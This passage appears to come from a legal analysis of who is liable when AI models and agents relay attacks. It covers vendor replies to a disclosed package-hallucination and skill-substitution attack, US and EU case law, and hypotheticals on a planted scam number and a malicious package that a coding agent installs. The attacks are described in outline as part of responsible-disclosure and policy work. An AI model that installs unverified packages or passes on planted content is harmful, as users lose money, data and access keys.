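| Cursor | 23 March | Not eligible for a bounty, because the programme excludes prompt injection |
| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug; the product team will decide whether to fix it |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Outside the bounty programmes unless it has a verifiable effect on a covered service |
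| OpenClaw | 6 May | Out of scope, because a trusted operator installed the skill |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Outside the programme; gave another address for reports on model behaviour |
| xAI | 7 May | Outside the programme; gave its safety team's address |
| ClawHub | 16 May | A real risk, but wrong names are a problem for client software; considering reserved names and stricter lookups |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Not a vulnerability, because the attack stayed inside the agent's container |

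Most of these replies are defensible individually, but together they leave no one responsible for the problem, and none of the ten promised a fix. GitHub blamed agents. Cursor, which makes an agent, excluded requests to clone an untrusted repository from its bug bounty. Anthropic, whose models run in several of the tested products, pointed out that other companies make those products. ClawHub said client software was responsible for the wrong names, but OpenClaw, the best-known client, had closed the same report ten days earlier.

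GitHub is right that anyone may register an available name and that no attacker had broken into its platform. But the attack also worked on GitHub's own Copilot Chat in some of the researchers' tests, so GitHub still needs to fix Copilot Chat even if the fault lies entirely in how agents behave.

OpenClaw's argument is weaker because an operator who asks for one skill hasn't agreed to trust a different one that the software installs instead.

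ClawHub objected that an attacker also has to get a malicious skill past its scans, which is a fair criticism of the experiment because the researchers published only harmless copies. But Trail of Bits got malicious skills past ClawHub's checks a few weeks later. NanoClaw's container protects the rest of the computer, but it didn't stop the test skill from sending out the user's conversation.

### What a bounty programme decides

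A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting certain kinds of flaw. Companies have good reasons to exclude invented names, because anyone can get a model to produce hundreds of them and a company can't fix each one separately as it would a bug in its code. "Outside the bounty programme" means that the company won't pay for the report under that programme. Whether the company should fix the product, and what it owes a user whose computer gets infected, are separate questions.

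Anthropic and xAI made this distinction themselves by giving the researchers other addresses. When the researchers wrote to them, xAI's safety team sent what looks like a standard acknowledgement, and Anthropic had not replied by the time they wrote the paper. Cursor turned down the bounty on 23 March, but the version of Cursor CLI dated 8 April searched far more often before cloning than the January version had. There is no evidence that the report caused the change.

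The replies could also matter in court. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm, and a dated reply is good evidence that it knew about the attack. A company can exclude invented names from its bounty programme and still appoint a team to handle reports of them, even when another company is partly to blame.

### Should the party with the cheapest fix pay?

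The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. American judges use a related test for negligence, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Under this test, people are negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

In the earlier example of a million login links, the malicious ones cost users $2 million, and the assistant could check them all for about $50,000. If the law leaves the loss with users, the company saves money by skipping the check, but it will run the check if it has to pay for the losses itself.

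Now suppose the check catches only half of the malicious links. Under a negligence rule, the company has taken reasonable care and owes nothing more, so users still lose $1 million. Under strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, the company pays that $1 million too, or about $1 per link, and probably recovers it through higher prices. This gives the company a reason to look for a better check, but also to stop linking to small businesses, which are the hardest to verify. Strict liability seems easier to justify when an agent installs software by itself, because the company's software controls every step up to the installation.

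Which party can fix the problem most cheaply depends on the attack. For an invented package name, it is usually the application, which can look the name up in a registry, while for a planted phone number it may be the search engine, which can change its ranking. Courts would also need cost figures that only the companies have. If only one party ever pays, the others have less reason to take care, so it makes sense to let a victim sue more than one.

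### Speaking, pointing and warning

Another argument is that a company vouches for what its product states as fact. If an assistant says "The airline's number is" and gives a number, the user has good reason to think the company stands behind it. Direct answers make the product attractive, so it seems fair that the company should take some responsibility for them. The argument is weaker if the assistant says it found the number in a directory and couldn't confirm it.

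Search engine companies have traditionally defended themselves by saying that they only point to other people's pages. That is reasonable for a list of ten links, where users can see that different people wrote the pages and can choose between them. But an assistant that gives a single phone number has already made that choice for the user.

Companies also argue that they warned users about mistakes. A general warning is a poor defence against planted content, because even a user who checks the linked source will find the same false number on the attacker's page.

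### Whether Section 230 covers a generated answer

In the United States, a company may defend itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This 1996 law stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not cover information the service helped create. No appeals court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's answer is protected.

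American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* describes both the position that the developer didn't create the particular answer and the position that the program composes new text instead of quoting existing sites. Companies may also argue that a chatbot merely "remixes" what others have written. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects that argument when the false claim didn't exist before the chatbot made it.

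Planted content differs from those cases because the false claim already existed on the attacker's page. Section 230 therefore looks like a stronger defence for an assistant that repeats a scammer's phone number than for one that invents an accusation. The assistant might lose the protection if it adds something of its own, such as the word "official". The defence looks weak for an invented package name, since nobody else provided the name. It looks weaker still when an agent installs the package, because the complaint is then mainly about what the agent did rather than what it published.

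Two rulings from March 2026 come closest to the problem of relayed scams. Both concerned Facebook ads that fraudsters used to push up the price of Chinese penny stocks. According to *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, the court denied Meta Section 230 protection in *Bouck*, where Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. It granted the protection in *Suddeth*, where the plaintiffs complained about how Facebook's algorithms had spread the ads. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost later because federal securities law overrode their claims.

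Courts have also accepted the defence where AI played a smaller part. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* cites *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which X kept its protection even though it used generative AI to moderate posts.

An expert told Fortune (2025) that Character.AI had not invoked Section 230 in a lawsuit over its chatbots, and that the law "almost certainly" doesn't cover AI-generated content. In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed explicitly excluding generative AI from Section 230's protection, but the bill did not become law.

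In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, made the defence less useful by ruling in *California v. Meta* that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial court refuses it Section 230 protection. Techdirt explains that the court treated the law as a defence against liability, not as immunity from being sued. The case was about social media, but the same rule would presumably apply to a company that makes an assistant. Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services will have to fight long and expensive lawsuits before they can win.

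### Courts on false answers and disclaimers

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The chatbot on Air Canada's website had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and that a page it linked to gave the correct rule. The tribunal rejected both arguments and awarded him about C$812. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

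*Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statements about its own fares. Its reasoning applies strongly to a business whose customer service assistant gives out a wrong number for that business, but less strongly to a general assistant that gives out one for another company.

In May 2025 a court in Georgia gave more weight to disclaimers. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about possible errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. Walters had also failed to show that OpenAI was careless or that the statement had caused any damage. Someone who loses money by calling a scammer's number that an assistant gave them has believed the answer and been harmed by it, so the ruling only modestly supports the idea that a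 disclaimer is enough.

A Munich court took a stricter view in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked two local publishers to scams and subscription traps. Techdirt reports that the court issued a temporary injunction and treated the overview as Google's own content, unlike a list of search results. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Richard Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges replied that the overview was "a self-contained statement" and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable. According to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews*, the judges also reasoned that the summaries would lose much of their usefulness if people had to verify every source. Malwarebytes' *Google can be liable for false AI Overviews, court rules* (2026) concludes that telling users to double-check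 may not protect the company.

Google said it would appeal, and nobody seems to have reported the outcome. It's also unclear how far the reasoning extends to planted content. The sources Google linked to didn't support its claims about the publishers, whereas an attacker's page does support the attacker's number. The injunction protected the businesses the statements were about but didn't compensate anyone who relied on those statements.

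In July 2026 Google also lost an attempt to end a defamation suit by the American activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't make Google liable.

### Negligence and defective software in the United States

A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care and that its carelessness caused the loss. American courts often reject negligence claims for lost money alone, without an injury or damaged property, although they make exceptions for some false statements made in the course of business. This is a serious obstacle for victims of phone scams, who usually lose only money.

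Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but courts have traditionally not treated information as a product. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using an encyclopedia of mushrooms. It held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. The court suggested in passing that it might treat software differently if the software doesn't work as intended.

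A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The judge let product liability claims against Character.AI proceed where they concerned defects in the app, but not where they concerned the ideas its chatbots expressed. If other courts follow this ruling, a victim would have a stronger case arguing that an agent installs packages without looking them up than arguing that one of its answers was false.

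The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That wording seems to fit an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer. It fits less well when an assistant gives its own user a scammer's phone number, since the user isn't obviously a third party and answering a question may not count as an action against anyone.

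### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), goes further by defining software as a product and making manufacturers liable for damage from defects even without proof of carelessness. A manufacturer is whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name, so a company that puts its brand on another developer's agent counts as one. The maker of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the model's developer. Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop and supply it outside commercial activity.

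Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider foreseeable uses, the product's instructions and any cybersecurity requirements. An agent that installs packages without looking them up could well fail this test, because the attack is well known and looking up a package takes little effort. But no court has applied the directive to such a case yet.

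Under its rules, any liability a company has for a relayed attack doesn't shrink when a third party, such as the attacker, also caused the damage, though it can shrink if the victim was at fault. The company can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit that liability. If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, which is a good reason to keep records of what its assistant checked.

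The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. If a program that an assistant recommended locks someone's family photos, the damage is of a kind the directive covers, but money stolen using a bank password the program copied is not.

ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) discusses this gap alongside an October warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will have to bear the resulting losses themselves.

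False information by itself probably falls outside the directive too. Its preamble says that information isn't a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice reached the same result under the old rules, in a case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A victim could argue that the assistant's software was defective because it failed to make a check, but a company would reply that the user received only information. That reply is much less convincing when the software itself installed the malware.

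EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Not all of them will make it:

- Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.
- By August 2026 Croatia and Lithuania had also adopted laws, and eight other countries had published bills, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), which has since had an update.
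- Germany passed its law in October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, confirms that it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December.
- Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

The delay matters to victims because they normally can't sue another private party under a directive until the country has passed its own law. The new rules also apply only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Courts will have to decide when an assistant launched earlier has changed enough to count as a new product.

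The EU had also planned a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made carelessness easier to prove, but the proposal was withdrawn. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility between the companies that build a model and those that use it. Members of the European Parliament disagree about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

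### A scam number read out to a consumer

A woman in Ohio asks a voice assistant for an airline's phone number. It reads out a number that a scammer planted on a university's website. She calls it, gives her card details to change a flight, and later finds $1,800 in charges she never agreed to.

She should start with her card issuer, because US law limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised credit card charges to $50. That rule wouldn't help if the scammer had persuaded her to transfer the money herself.

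In that case, she might sue the company behind the assistant. She has a good argument that the company was careless, since the assistant could have opened the airline's contact page. She also heard no link or warning that could have made her suspicious. But the company can reply that the number came from somebody else's page, which is the strongest form of the Section 230 defence, and that she lost only money. She might well lose, even though the company could have prevented the scam far more easily than she could.

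Her chances against the others look worse. The university let outsiders upload files but probably didn't know about this one. If a separate search engine supplied the page, Section 230 is more likely to protect the search engine than the assistant. She acted reasonably in calling a number that the assistant had presented as the airline's.

In Germany, she could use the Munich ruling to argue that the company made the statement itself. The new product liability law wouldn't cover the lost money, so she would have to rely on her contract with the company or on other national law. She would have a much stronger case in either country if the assistant had belonged to the airline, because the airline knows its own number and, as in *Moffatt*, would have been speaking about its own business.

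### A malicious package installed by a company's agent

In 2027 a company in Hamburg launches an app that stores customers' family photos and prints albums. A developer there tells a coding agent to add a page layout. The model makes up a package name, which an attacker had registered the month before, and the agent installs the package without looking it up. The package steals the company's access keys and deletes thousands of photos. Rebuilding the systems and replacing lost orders costs the company €60,000.

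The maker of the agent is responsible for the installation, because its software could have checked the package. The photo company shares responsibility for the size of the loss, because it ran the agent on a machine with keys to the customers' photos. If the model developer already knew that its model kept inventing the package's name, it could have told the registry. The registry bears little responsibility unless it failed to act on a report about the package.

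The law may divide the cost quite differently. Customers can claim for the destroyed photos under the new German law because the photos are private data. They can most easily sue the photo company, which made the app they used. That company can't reduce its liability by blaming the attacker, but it could try to recover some of the money from the maker of the agent. Customers whose personal details leaked may have separate claims under data protection law.

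The photo company can't use the directive to recover its own €60,000, because it isn't a natural person. It has to rely on its contract with the agent's maker. If the company pays €800 a month and the contract limits claims to one year's fees, it can recover at most €9,600. German courts don't enforce every such limit in standard terms, but challenging this one in court could cost more than the extra €50,400 the company might win.

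The photo company has the most influence before it signs the contract. It can ask the agent's maker to look up every package before installing it, keep a record of each check, and accept a higher liability limit for losses that follow from a skipped check. A small customer may not get all of these terms, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement to keep its access keys off the machine where the agent works.
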